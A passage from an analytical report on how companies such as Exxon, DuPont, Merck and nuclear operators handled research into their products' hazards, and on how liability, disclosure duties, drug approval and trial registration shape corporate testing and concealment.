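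A forecast can turn out right even if the forecaster had little confidence in it, so accuracy in hindsight doesn't prove what Exxon believed at the time. The stated uncertainty is better evidence. It was about ±21% for Exxon's projections and ±16% for independent ones, and Exxon's range excluded zero human-caused warming.

In public, however, Exxon expressed doubt about climate science. A 1988 internal memo recommended that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. In 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that science could not confirm that fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. In 2015 his successor, Rex Tillerson, said that nobody really knew how the climate would differ at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide rather than 450, because "the models simply are not that good". Exxon's own scientists had projected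 in 1982 that the temperature difference would be 1.3°C.

Supran and Oreskes have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns for investors to sell their fossil fuel shares, but their calculations use public documents that others can check. A stronger reservation is that Exxon did not keep its climate science secret. Five of the 12 sources were peer-reviewed publications, and outside scientists knew as much as Exxon did. The argument that Exxon obscured the risks rests on the contrast between that science and what its executives told everyone else.

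### Exxon's reply and the New York case

Supran called the paper "the nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's claim to have been falsely accused, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). The company replied that its understanding of the climate had developed and that its critics were presenting internal policy debates as a disinformation campaign. It had also objected that an earlier comparison by Supran and Oreskes blurred the distinction between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. That objection is fair for Mobil's advertisements in the 1990s, but it doesn't apply to statements the merged company made in 2000 and 2015.

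ExxonMobil can also point to a court victory. In 2018 New York's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it had misled investors about how it allowed for the cost of future climate rules when planning projects. In December 2019, after a trial, Justice Barry Ostrager ruled that the state had failed to prove its case. He stressed that he was deciding a claim of securities fraud and that nothing in his opinion absolved the company of responsibility for contributing to climate change. The ruling also didn't settle whether ExxonMobil had misled the public about the science.

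### The Global Climate Coalition

The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association in the United States, commissioned a report in 1968 that linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps, as Bommasani and colleagues recount. An engineer later told the institute's climate task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months after that, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that promoted further growth in fossil fuels and played down the climate risk.

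Oil, coal, electricity and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose mandatory cuts in emissions. The coalition told the public that scientists did not understand the role of greenhouse gases well. Yet in 1995 its own technical advisers wrote in a draft primer for members that the basic science of the greenhouse effect was well established. The draft also rebutted climate sceptics' main arguments, but the coalition cut the rebuttal from the final version. After President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty to limit emissions, the State Department wrote in notes that the coalition had influenced him.

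By then many of the coalition's best-known members had left. BP and Shell left in the late 1990s, followed by Ford, DaimlerChrysler, Texaco and General Motors between December 1999 and March 2000. BP's chief executive, John Browne, had argued that companies should discuss climate policy once they could no longer rule out the danger, without waiting for proof. Shell disagreed with the coalition about Kyoto, and Ford thought membership was damaging its environmental credibility. All of these companies still depended on oil, so reputation and the prospect of regulation probably mattered more to them than any change in their business.

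The companies that left also gave up little. The coalition reorganized in 2000 to admit only trade associations, and BP and Shell still belonged to the American Petroleum Institute. A company could withdraw its name from the campaign while still paying dues to an association that continued it. ExxonMobil kept publicly questioning the science into the 2010s.

### DuPont changes sides

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and foam, were drifting into the stratosphere. There the CFCs would release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet radiation. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, went from resisting regulation to asking for it.

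DuPont and other manufacturers spent $3 to $5 million on academic research into the theory and urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat. According to Greenpeace, a critic of the company, DuPont's chairman dismissed the theory in a trade magazine in 1975 as "a science fiction tale". In 1979 the company emphasized that nobody had yet detected any ozone loss. These statements were one-sided, but Maxwell and Briscoe describe no internal finding that contradicted them, so on that evidence DuPont was lobbying against a rule more than it was obscuring research.

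The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, after consumers had already begun to avoid them. European governments rejected such a ban, and American manufacturers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. When the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits in 1980, DuPont helped organize an industry group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to oppose them. New reports then lowered the predicted ozone loss to 2–4%, the Reagan administration showed little interest in regulating, and DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes.

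In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont endorsed international limits on CFCs in September 1986 and supported the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that required CFC production to fall by half. Early in 1988 it told US senators that severe cuts would be unwarranted. But in March an expert panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont decided to stop making CFCs.

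### Patents, science or fear of American rules

DuPont may have given up CFCs because it expected to profit more from the substitutes. These were hard to make, so few companies could compete, and DuPont expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. CFCs were barely profitable and brought in only about 2% of the company's sales. This explanation is more plausible than some observers' suggestion that DuPont acted because its CFC patents were running out. Company officials denied that, and the patents had expired in the 1940s.

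This explains why DuPont could afford a ban, but not why it waited until 1986 to support one. Its scientists had identified possible substitutes by the late 1970s. Richard Heckert, a later chairman, wrote that these "could never hope to compete" because they cost more than CFCs. DuPont needed a rule that would force its customers to switch and would also cover its competitors.

DuPont said it had followed the science. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect of the 1988 decision during the week it was made. The evidence had become much stronger that month, and one of DuPont's scientists had served on the panel that reported it, so science explains the speed of that decision fairly well. It explains DuPont's actions in 1986 less well, because researchers were still arguing about what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. DuPont's scientists reassessed the risk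 that summer, but they used models and assumptions similar to those in a report from the year before and were responding largely to renewed growth in CFC production.

The threat of American regulation seems to explain better when DuPont moved. By 1986 DuPont's environmental manager and the director of the industry alliance both thought that strict domestic regulation was inevitable unless the industry acted. DuPont had already seen what happened when the United States regulated alone, and its support for the treaty depended on assurances from American officials that European producers would gain no advantage. The science made the threat of regulation credible, and the substitutes made a worldwide rule worth having.

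DuPont changed its arguments as its products changed. Once it had committed to substitutes, it stopped stressing the uncertainty and warned about the danger of delay. Some of the substitutes also damaged ozone, though less, and when environmental groups proposed banning them, DuPont told Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies were ready. Years later it supported a phase-out of hydrofluorocarbons, another group of coolants. A DuPont manager explains in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that chemical companies like his earn their money when a product is new and again when it is leaving the market.

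### When a competitor wants the rule

A rule can raise a firm's costs and still leave it better off if it hurts a competitor more. Political scientists who study climate laws have used a standard model of competition to work out how much more. Two firms make the same product, each decides how much to produce, and the price falls as their combined output rises. If a rule adds c₁ to one firm's cost per unit and c₂ to the other's, the first firm's profit is

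(a − 2c₁ + c₂)² / 9,

where a is the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the cost of making a unit without the rule. The first firm gains only if the rule adds more than twice as much to its competitor's costs as to its own.

Suppose a is 100, so each firm earns about 1,111 before the rule. If the rule adds 5 to the cleaner firm's unit cost and 20 to the dirtier firm's, the cleaner firm's profit rises to 1,344 and the dirtier firm's falls to 469. If it instead adds 15 to the cleaner firm's unit cost and 20 to the dirtier firm's, the cleaner firm's profit also falls, to 900. In both cases the firms earn less in total under the rule, so a trade association that tried to maximize its members' combined profit would oppose it even when the cleaner firm stood to gain.

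In 2009 the US House of Representatives passed a bill to cap greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Among 8,216 publicly traded American firms, those whose competitors were more often in coal-dependent areas were more likely to lobby for it. Firms whose competitors were one standard deviation more disadvantaged in this way than average were about 70% more likely to lobby for the bill, though few firms did. This is only a correlation, but individual cases fit it. Exelon, a power company that generated over 90% of its electricity from nuclear plants, expected a large profit from the bill and left the US Chamber of Commerce in protest at the Chamber's opposition to climate rules.

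Other companies joined for tactical reasons. BP, Shell and Duke Energy, which relied mainly on coal, supported a cap when some federal regulation looked likely. The polluting companies' support depended on generous free permits. Duke's chief executive had said in 2005 that when a parade forms in Washington, a company can let the parade walk over it or "jump in front of the parade and pretend it's yours". BP and Shell also remained in the American Petroleum Institute while it worked against the bill, which never passed the Senate.

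Companies in an industry may therefore be less divided than they appear in public. Even a real split doesn't silence the firms on the other side. Exelon's support gave ExxonMobil no reason to change its position, because ExxonMobil couldn't sell nuclear power instead.

### Hostages of each other

Nuclear power companies had no cleaner competitor pressing for stricter rules, yet they began to police one another after 1979. That March, a stuck valve and operator mistakes led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The same kind of valve had stuck 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had recovered in time, but the lesson was never passed on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

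*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) draws on more than a hundred interviews to explain what changed. The title describes the executives' position. The public and the government judged nuclear power as a whole, so an accident at the worst-run plant could close the best-run one. Each company therefore had a stake in how the others ran their reactors.

Within the year the companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. In a closed session each year, the institute also shows chief executives a ranking of the operators from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. Executives near the bottom sit among colleagues whose businesses their plants are putting at risk.

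Protest and regulation contributed to the change, as did pressure from other companies. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces nuclear safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to identify each plant's faults, and credits the accident with bringing more regulation and tougher enforcement. The two explanations are compatible, because managers take a warning from colleagues more seriously when a regulator can shut the plant. At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, the institute had complained for years with little result. The management changed only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987 on learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

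Companies inspect each other because an accident at one plant can ruin them all. The same shared risk leads them to keep the results private, since a terrible report on one plant can frighten people who live near any of the others. The institute argues that operators speak more frankly when their answers stay confidential, which is plausible. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit allowed the commission to withhold the institute's reports from a public interest group that had asked for them.

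Like nuclear plant operators, cigarette makers could each be hurt by what the others did, and this shared interest led them to agree not to advertise one brand as safer than another. They acted differently from the nuclear industry largely because companies can hide a slow disease for decades by staying silent, which they can't do with a meltdown.

Two decades of peer inspection didn't make every operator honest. In 2001 the commission wanted Davis-Besse to shut down by the end of the year so inspectors could look for cracks. Its operator, a subsidiary of FirstEnergy, persuaded the commission to wait until February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a deep cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel. In 2006 the subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements to the commission. This conduct fits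 the definition of obscuring research on risk to delay regulation.

### Keeping the profit without the hazard

| Industry | Could firms deal with the hazard and keep most of their profit? | Did firms act together? | Did an important firm gain from stricter rules? | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | No | Yes | No | Denied the harm for decades |
| Oil | No | Yes | No major oil company, though some power companies did | Exxon stressed doubt into the 2010s |
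| CFCs | Yes, if the rule covered competitors | Yes | Yes, DuPont | Disputed the science, then supported a ban |
| Nuclear power | Yes, by running plants better | Yes | No | Inspected each other and kept the results private |

Companies in all four industries coordinated, tobacco companies to spread doubt and nuclear companies to find faults, so coordination doesn't explain why the industries behaved differently. Rivalry helps explain why DuPont changed its position, but nuclear operators improved without a competitor that wanted stricter rules.

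The best way to separate the cases is by whether a company's business depended on the hazard itself, not just on the product. A nuclear company relied on its reactors as heavily as Exxon relied on oil, but it could make a reactor safer and keep selling electricity. DuPont could sell a different coolant. Exxon, however, could not sell petrol that produced no carbon dioxide, and cigarette makers had no harmless cigarette to offer.

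DuPont disputed the science for more than a decade even though it depended little on CFCs, but its low dependence made the dispute easier to abandon. A company's dependence on a product can also change with the law. DuPont dropped its research on substitutes when the threat of regulation faded, and raised spending on it to its usual level for research only after the Montreal Protocol guaranteed a market for the substitutes.

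## Who holds the evidence and what the law rewards

The law can affect a company's research into its product's harms as well as its research into substitutes. If a company will lose lawsuits because of what a study finds, but loses nothing by not having a study, its cheapest option may be not to do one, or to keep the findings secret if it already has.

### Choosing ignorance

In American law, people who blame a product for an illness have to prove that it more likely than not made them ill. Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that this rule rewards manufacturers who don't test. Victims rarely have the means to run animal experiments or follow thousands of people for years. The manufacturer could do this research more easily, but if it found harm, it would give victims the proof they lack. Finding no harm wouldn't help it much, because courts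 don't reliably protect companies that have tested thoroughly.

Wagner distinguishes questions that science can't answer from questions that nobody has paid to answer. Showing with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million would take about six million rodents. But a first screening takes only one or two laboratory tests, and a full cancer study cost $2 to $4 million in the mid-1990s. Courts make the victim bear the burden of both kinds of missing evidence.

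In 1984 the National Research Council estimated that about 80% of the roughly 48,500 chemicals in ordinary commerce had no toxicity data. Scientists could make even a partial hazard assessment for only about 10% of them, compared with 92% of drugs and 94% of pesticides, which need a regulator's approval. These figures show that companies test more when they have to, but not how much of the neglect is due to the rule on causation. Companies also had other reasons not to test, since customers tend to assume that products are safe and competitors can use published safety research without paying for it.

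The argument also applies mainly to diseases that develop slowly and have many possible causes. Wagner makes an exception for immediate injuries and for rare diseases linked to a single substance, such as angiosarcoma and vinyl chloride. Victims can often prove those cases without the manufacturer's research, so ignorance protects the manufacturer much less.

### When a duty to disclose backfires

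*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that requiring companies to publish whatever they find about their products' risks can leave the public with less information, because some companies will stop testing.

In one of their examples, scaled up to 100 customers per firm, 90 customers would pay up to $5 for a harmless version of the product and 10 would pay up to $7. The product costs nothing to make, but it does each user either $4 or $6 of harm, with a 25% chance that the harm is $4. The firm pays no compensation, so customers subtract the harm they expect from the price they will pay. Half of all firms can discover the true figure for $20, and the rest would have to spend $100.

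If nobody tests the product, customers expect $5.50 of harm. Only the ten keenest will buy, at $1.50 each, and the firm earns $15. If the firm can show that the harm is only $4, it can sell to all 100 customers at $1 each. If it has to admit that the harm is $6, it can sell only to the ten keenest, also at $1 each.

| Rule | Earnings without a test | Earnings if the test finds low harm | Earnings if the test finds high harm | Average gain from testing |
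|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms must disclose | $15.00 | $100 | $10.00 | $17.50 |
| Firms may stay silent | $12.90 | $100 | $12.90 | $21.80 |

When firms must disclose their results, a test is worth $17.50 to a firm and costs at least $20, so nobody tests. When firms may stay silent, customers can't tell a firm with a bad result from one that never tested. They raise their estimate of the harm from silent firms' products to $5.71, because some of those firms may be hiding bad results. A test is now worth $21.80, so the firms that can test for $20 do so, and a quarter of those get good results and announce them. After subtracting the cost of the tests, the average benefit to society rises from $15 to about $16.30 per firm.

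The result reverses if the chance of low harm is 80%. Firms with cheap tests then test under either rule, and a duty to disclose is better for society ($79 versus $70) because it stops customers from buying a product that does them more harm than good. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple way to tell in advance which rule will be better.

The argument that companies will test more if they are allowed to hide bad results is weaker when the people at risk are not customers. A family living near a chemical plant can't punish the company's silence by refusing to buy its product, and the company earns nothing extra by reassuring them. Being allowed to hide bad results therefore gives the company little additional reason to test.

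Polinsky and Shavell find that the choice of rule doesn't matter under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for all the harm its product does, even if it wasn't careless. Customers who expect full compensation don't need to know the risk, while the firm wants to know it to set a price. Wagner had already objected to an earlier argument of Shavell's on the grounds that a firm pays only if victims can prove what caused the harm, and for diseases that develop slowly, the firm may hold the only evidence.

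### What DuPont and 3M knew about PFAS

PFAS, or "forever chemicals", are a family of thousands of compounds that repel oil and water and hardly break down in the environment. In 1951 DuPont began using one of them, PFOA, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. It bought the chemical, which it called C8, from 3M.

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required a manufacturer to tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it obtained information suggesting that a chemical posed a substantial risk. But the act let companies continue selling chemicals already in use, such as PFOA, without first showing that they were safe. To order tests, the EPA generally had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which is difficult without test results. (Congress made it easier for the agency to order tests in 2016.)

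*The Devil they Knew* (Gaber, Bero and Woodruff, 2023) compared 39 internal documents from the two companies, dated 1961 to 2006, with the published research. In 1961 DuPont's chief of toxicology reported that Teflon materials enlarged rats' livers at low doses. By 1970 DuPont's laboratory had found C8 "highly toxic when inhaled". In 1979 two dogs died after a single dose. A survey of workers in the early 1980s covered eight pregnancies and recorded two babies with eye defects. DuPont moved women away from the chemical but told employees, "We know of no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont."

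Two cases out of eight were a good reason to investigate and to tell the workers, though too few to establish a cause. The animal studies used high doses, and evidence that a chemical poisons a dog at those doses doesn't show that traces of it in drinking water cause cancer. Gaber and colleagues' conclusion that the companies were forty years ahead of public health researchers is therefore clearer for toxicity in general than for the diseases that scientists later linked to PFOA.

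The evidence that DuPont withheld information from the government is more specific. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama, 2005), a memo by the EPA's head of enforcement, describes 1981 data showing that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The EPA had seen this transfer only in animals. DuPont also learned in the 1980s that tap water near the plant contained more PFOA than the company's own guideline of 1 part per billion. In 1997 the EPA asked for all "known toxicological information" about the chemical, and DuPont's reply left out the 1981 data.

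The EPA learned of both findings in March 2001 from Robert Bilott, a lawyer who had obtained the documents while suing DuPont. It calculated a theoretical maximum penalty of $183.8 million for the 1981 data alone, but settled the whole case in 2005 for $10.25 million plus $6.25 million in environmental projects. DuPont had been ready to argue that the data only confirmed animal results it had already submitted, and that most of the claim was too old. The company settled without admitting liability, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data*.

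Regulators who started with so little evidence set weak limits. In 2002 the EPA required DuPont to supply clean water to neighbours whose water contained more than 150 parts per billion of PFOA. That level, chosen by a team formed under a state order, was 150 times DuPont's own guideline. By 2017 the threshold had dropped to 0.07 parts per billion, according to EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements*.

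Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies relied more on silence than on manufactured doubt. They looked for six known strategies and found four, with no sign that the companies had funded favourable research. But 39 documents gathered by one plaintiffs' lawyer can't show what the companies didn't do. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites other industry documents that describe a plan to "command the science" on PFAS. The companies weren't completely silent, either. In 1980, 3M's medical director published a paper reporting these chemicals in workers' blood, though it said the workers had suffered no ill effects.

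DuPont's dealings with the EPA are a better example of obscuring research to delay regulation than the asbestos companies' letters, because DuPont kept the evidence from the agency that could have acted on it. Its intent to avoid regulation is still an inference, though a fairly strong one.

### Thirty-three years until the bill

In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) use DuPont's files to examine whether the company's silence made financial sense. In 1984, after finding PFOA in local water supplies, executives met to decide whether to stop using it, keep using it but control the pollution, or carry on as before. They chose the last option, and the company doubled production. DuPont knew about the problem, since people inside the company called PFOA its "number one legal issue".

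DuPont didn't begin paying large sums until 2017. At a discount rate of about 7% a year, a $1 billion penalty in 2017 was worth only $100 million in 1984. Shapira and Zingales calculate that continuing to pollute without controls could have been more profitable if executives thought they had less than a 19% chance of being caught and punished. Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales argue that it was probably below 19%, because several unlikely events had to coincide before the company paid.

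Liability had failed to deter DuPont, but a lawsuit exposed the company. Bilott found the documents because a court made DuPont hand them over, and lawsuits also forced tobacco and asbestos companies to hand over internal files. The threat of being sued can discourage research and encourage safer products, and a lawsuit can eventually reveal what a company knew.

Which effect is strongest depends largely on whether victims could win without the company's research, and how soon. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its product is dangerous. A test costs $3 million, a safer design costs $20 million, and the damages for selling a dangerous product would be $1 billion. Testing, and redesigning the product if necessary, costs $5 million on average. Staying ignorant costs an average of $100 million multiplied by the chance that victims could prove their case anyway. If the company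 would pay damages immediately, testing saves money if that chance is above 5%. If it would pay 33 years later, the chance has to be above about 50% at DuPont's discount rate.

A ladder maker easily passes either threshold, because anyone can see that the ladder broke. It may have a reason to take care even without the threat of a lawsuit. *Economic Analysis of Products Liability* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2010) shows that if customers can see how careful a firm is, they will pay less for a careless firm's product. A chemical company whose product causes a common cancer decades later may pass neither threshold.

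Raising the damages makes testing more attractive in this example, but it also gives a company that already knows about a danger more reason to hide it. Shapira and Zingales therefore prefer reforms that bring information out sooner. They would also change the rules on interest so that a penalty grows as fast as the company's investments and the company gains nothing by delaying it.

### Approval before sale

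Drug companies can't profit from ignorance in the same way, because an untested drug can't go on sale. In the United States, the maker has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug is safe and, since 1962, that it works. The company pays for the research, and government scientists examine the results. Mandatory testing also avoids the problem Polinsky and Shavell identified, because a duty to disclose can't discourage tests the company has to run anyway.

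Requiring approval delays good drugs as well as bad ones. In the early 1990s, a new drug took 10 to 12 years and an average of $231 million to develop, according to a paper that Wagner cites, and patients went without it in the meantime. Approval also depends on trials that are usually too short and too small to reveal harms that are rare or slow to appear.

Much can still go wrong, as it did with the painkiller Vioxx, which the FDA approved in 1999. Its maker, Merck, ran a trial called VIGOR, in which about 8,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis took either Vioxx or an older painkiller, naproxen. Vioxx caused fewer serious stomach problems, but 20 people taking it had heart attacks, compared with 4 taking naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen had protected the heart. For that to explain the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent four out of five heart attacks, far more than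 aspirin does.

The *New England Journal of Medicine* article on the trial, published in November 2000, reported only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The other three happened after the cut-off date for counting heart problems, which was earlier than the one for stomach problems. All three patients were at low risk of heart disease, and leaving them out made the danger look confined to people who should have been taking aspirin. The authors defended the cut-off as part of the trial's plan. In 2005 the journal's editors published an "expression of concern", noting that at least two of the authors had known about the three heart attacks months before the article came out.

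Merck gave the FDA the full count, and the agency posted it online in February 2001. Approval rules therefore gave the regulator evidence that the journal's readers lacked. But the FDA could not order a new warning at the time, so it negotiated with Merck until April 2002 while doctors kept prescribing the drug. In September 2004 a trial comparing Vioxx with a placebo found that the drug roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Merck withdrew it. About 20 million Americans had taken it. In 2007 Merck agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle lawsuits, without admitting fault.

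Merck's handling of Vioxx is a clearer example of a company sharing research selectively with doctors than of one hiding it from a regulator. The case also shows that a regulator can have the evidence and still act slowly. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA the power to order safety warnings and further studies.

### Registering trials in advance

The month Merck withdrew Vioxx, leading medical journals announced that they would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it publicly before enrolling patients. The immediate cause was another drug, the antidepressant Paxil. New York's attorney general had sued GlaxoSmithKline that June, accusing it of hiding trials in which Paxil did not help children. A 2007 law went further, requiring companies to post the results of many trials within about a year of finishing them.

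Outsiders can use a register to learn that a trial exists and ask what happened to it. The register also records in advance what the researchers plan to measure. It would have revealed the omission in the VIGOR article only if the entry had included the two cut-off dates.

Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US public institute before and after 2000, when registering such trials became standard. Seventeen of the 30 earlier trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 later ones. A drop that large suggests that researchers had been choosing which results to emphasize, although treatments may also have become harder to improve on. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that only 41% of the trials covered by the 2007 law had reported their results on time.

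### Other ways to get the evidence out

Few products need approval before sale, so governments and courts have tried weaker checks. Ezell and Bucknall suggest several of these for AI developers, including outside assessments and protection for whistleblowers.

**Independent research.** To settle a class action by residents, DuPont agreed to pay for a study of PFOA's effects on people near its plant. The two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, known as the C8 Science Panel, who drew on health data and blood samples from about 69,000 people. In 2011 and 2012 they reported probable links to kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis and other conditions. DuPont had agreed not to dispute that PFOA could cause any disease on the panel's list. This removed much of the burden that Wagner describes. DuPont and its successor company later paid $670.7 million to settle more than 3,500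 claims.

It took a lawsuit to give the panel money, independence and access to the people exposed. Some outside scientists who had tried to study PFOA earlier told Shapira and Zingales that they had been rebuffed. Gaber and colleagues add that until at least 1990 nobody sold the radioactively labelled PFOA that researchers use to follow the chemical through the body.

Companies that make or import large amounts of a chemical must report this to the EPA, which publishes much of the information in a database. According to the National Law Review, the Center for Environmental Health used the database to identify importers that had failed to report, and took legal action. The group's *CEH achieves 15 legal agreements with companies* lists the resulting reports as covering more than 150 chemicals, totalling over 12 billion pounds. This worked because outsiders could compare each company's filings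 with other evidence of what it imported. They had no similar way to discover an unpublished toxicity study in a company's files.

Outsiders can check for harm directly when they can see a company's studies. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials of GlaxoSmithKline's diabetes drug Avandia and estimated that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. Many of the trials were unpublished, but Nissen and Wolski could find them because the Paxil settlement had made the company post its results online. The FDA restricted Avandia in 2010, then lifted most of the restrictions in 2013 after reviewing a larger trial.

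**Whistleblowers.** Even requiring approval before sale fails if a company invents its data. In 2005 Dinesh Thakur, a former manager at the generic drug maker Ranbaxy, told the FDA that the company had fabricated test results in its applications. Ranbaxy pleaded guilty in 2013 and paid $500 million, of which Thakur received about $48 million. He qualified for a share because American law rewards people who expose fraud against the government, and public health programmes had bought the drugs. An employee who had exposed DuPont's water tests could have claimed protection from retaliation under the Toxic Substances Control Act, but no reward. Shapira and Zingales propose extending the reward to people who expose environmental harm. Ranbaxy is an encouraging precedent, though the case took eight years.

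**Audits.** In 1991 the EPA invited chemical companies to search their own files for risk findings they should have reported, and to settle past violations on fixed terms. By the EPA's count, 123 companies, including DuPont, had settled by 1996. But the agency didn't learn about the contaminated tap water until Bilott's letter in 2001. When the EPA sued, DuPont argued that the audit agreement had waived penalties for this kind of contamination. The judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the agreement's terms, and the EPA stopped seeking penalties on that charge for any period after the 1996 settlement.

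## What the historical record can prove

Lawsuits made the internal files of tobacco, asbestos and PFAS companies public, and historians studied those companies because the files revealed misconduct. The record omits companies that kept their secrets, and usually also those that found a danger and reported it. It is therefore risky to conclude that the features the exposed companies shared explain their behaviour.

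### The companies nobody writes about

Suppose 1,000 companies each learn that a product may be dangerous, and 100 of them obscure the evidence. The table divides the companies by how quickly the harm appears, using invented numbers.

| | Obscured the evidence | Did not | Share that obscured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow harm | 80 | 720 | 10% |
| Fast harm | 20 | 180 | 10% |

A historian who studies only the 100 guilty companies can't tell whether slow harms encourage deception, because those 100 cases could be the same either way. Of these companies, 80 sold products with slow harms, but slow harms are just as common among the honest companies. If the honest companies had instead included 120 with slow harms and 780 with fast ones, 40% of the slow-harm companies would have obscured the evidence, compared with 2.5% of the others.

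Undetected cases distort the record further. If lawyers uncover half of the 80 slow-harm cases but only 2 of the 20 fast-harm ones, 95% of the known cases will involve slow harms. Slow harms could instead be underrepresented, since a harm that nobody traces produces no lawsuits.

There is a little evidence about the missing companies. Since 1977 the EPA has received over 20,000 reports of substantial risks from chemicals, according to the EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances*. Companies evidently often disclose risks when the law requires it, but the total doesn't show how many findings they withheld.

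In *Non-disclosure of developmental neurotoxicity studies obstructs the safety assessment of pesticides*, Mie and Rudén (2023) came closer to measuring how often companies fail to disclose studies. A company seeking approval for a pesticide in the European Union must submit every toxicity study it has performed. Mie and Rudén took 35 studies of harm to the developing nervous system that companies had given to American regulators and checked whether the matching European files included them. Nine of the studies, or 26%, were missing. This method can't count studies that went to neither regulator, and the result doesn't prove that anyone left the nine out on purpose.

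*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) concluded that only about a third of securities fraud comes to light in normal times, though its estimates range from 29% to 52% depending on the kind of misconduct counted. The estimates rely on what happened after the auditing firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, when its former clients came under extra scrutiny that exposed older frauds. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the difference in detection rates shows how much fraud normally stays hidden. A toxicity study may be easier or harder to hide than false accounts, so the figure may not apply to risk research.

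### Sugar, fat and the Harvard review

Even when historians have a company's files, they can disagree about what the files mean. In 1967 three Harvard nutritionists, McGandy, Hegsted and Stare, published a review of the dietary causes of heart disease in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It blamed fat and cholesterol and played down the evidence against sugar. The journal's readers did not know about the role of a trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation. Almost fifty years later, Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016) reported in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* that the foundation had sponsored the review. According to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, the foundation had also initiated the work, examined drafts and set out to protect sugar's reputation.

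The historians Johns and Oppenheimer replied in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018) that the documents contained no smoking gun. Much of their argument, summarized in CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018), concerns the order of events. Hegsted's team had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for that study and was dismayed by the result. The sugar industry learned of the findings only afterwards, and then paid the team to review the literature.

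Johns and Oppenheimer added that the Harvard group held the mainstream view. The American Heart Association had already advised Americans to eat less saturated fat. Food companies funded scientists on both sides of the debate, and journals didn't yet require authors to disclose such funding. Slate Star Codex's *Some Context For That NYT Sugar Article* (2016) had also warned that industry funding was so common that singling out one example would lead people to overcorrect.

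The case against sugar was weak in the 1960s. *Fat, Sugar, Whole Grains and Heart Disease* explains that it rested mainly on comparisons of diet and heart disease between countries, which differ in many other ways. Scientists now blame sugar more and saturated fat less, so a modern reader can easily mistake a reasonable judgment from that time for a cover-up.

Kearns, Schmidt and Apollonio replied in a letter to *Science*, *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018), that the review had applied a double standard to the evidence against sugar, whatever the reviewers believed. They also denied ever concluding that the review had meaningfully shaped policy. Johns and Oppenheimer responded by quoting the team's remarks to journalists, including one that the review had helped to "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". UCSF had made a similar claim in the headline of its press release,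 *Sugar Papers Reveal Industry Role in Shifting National Heart Disease Focus* (2016).

The documents are good evidence of what the foundation wanted, but not of what Hegsted would have written without its money. Johns and Oppenheimer have the better argument on that second point, because his team had recently reached the same conclusion when it went against a different sponsor's interests. But a sincere scientist can still write a lopsided review, and a review isn't fair just because the practices behind it were common. The foundation's choice of scientists looks like industrial selection, but the foundation also set an objective for the review and read the drafts.

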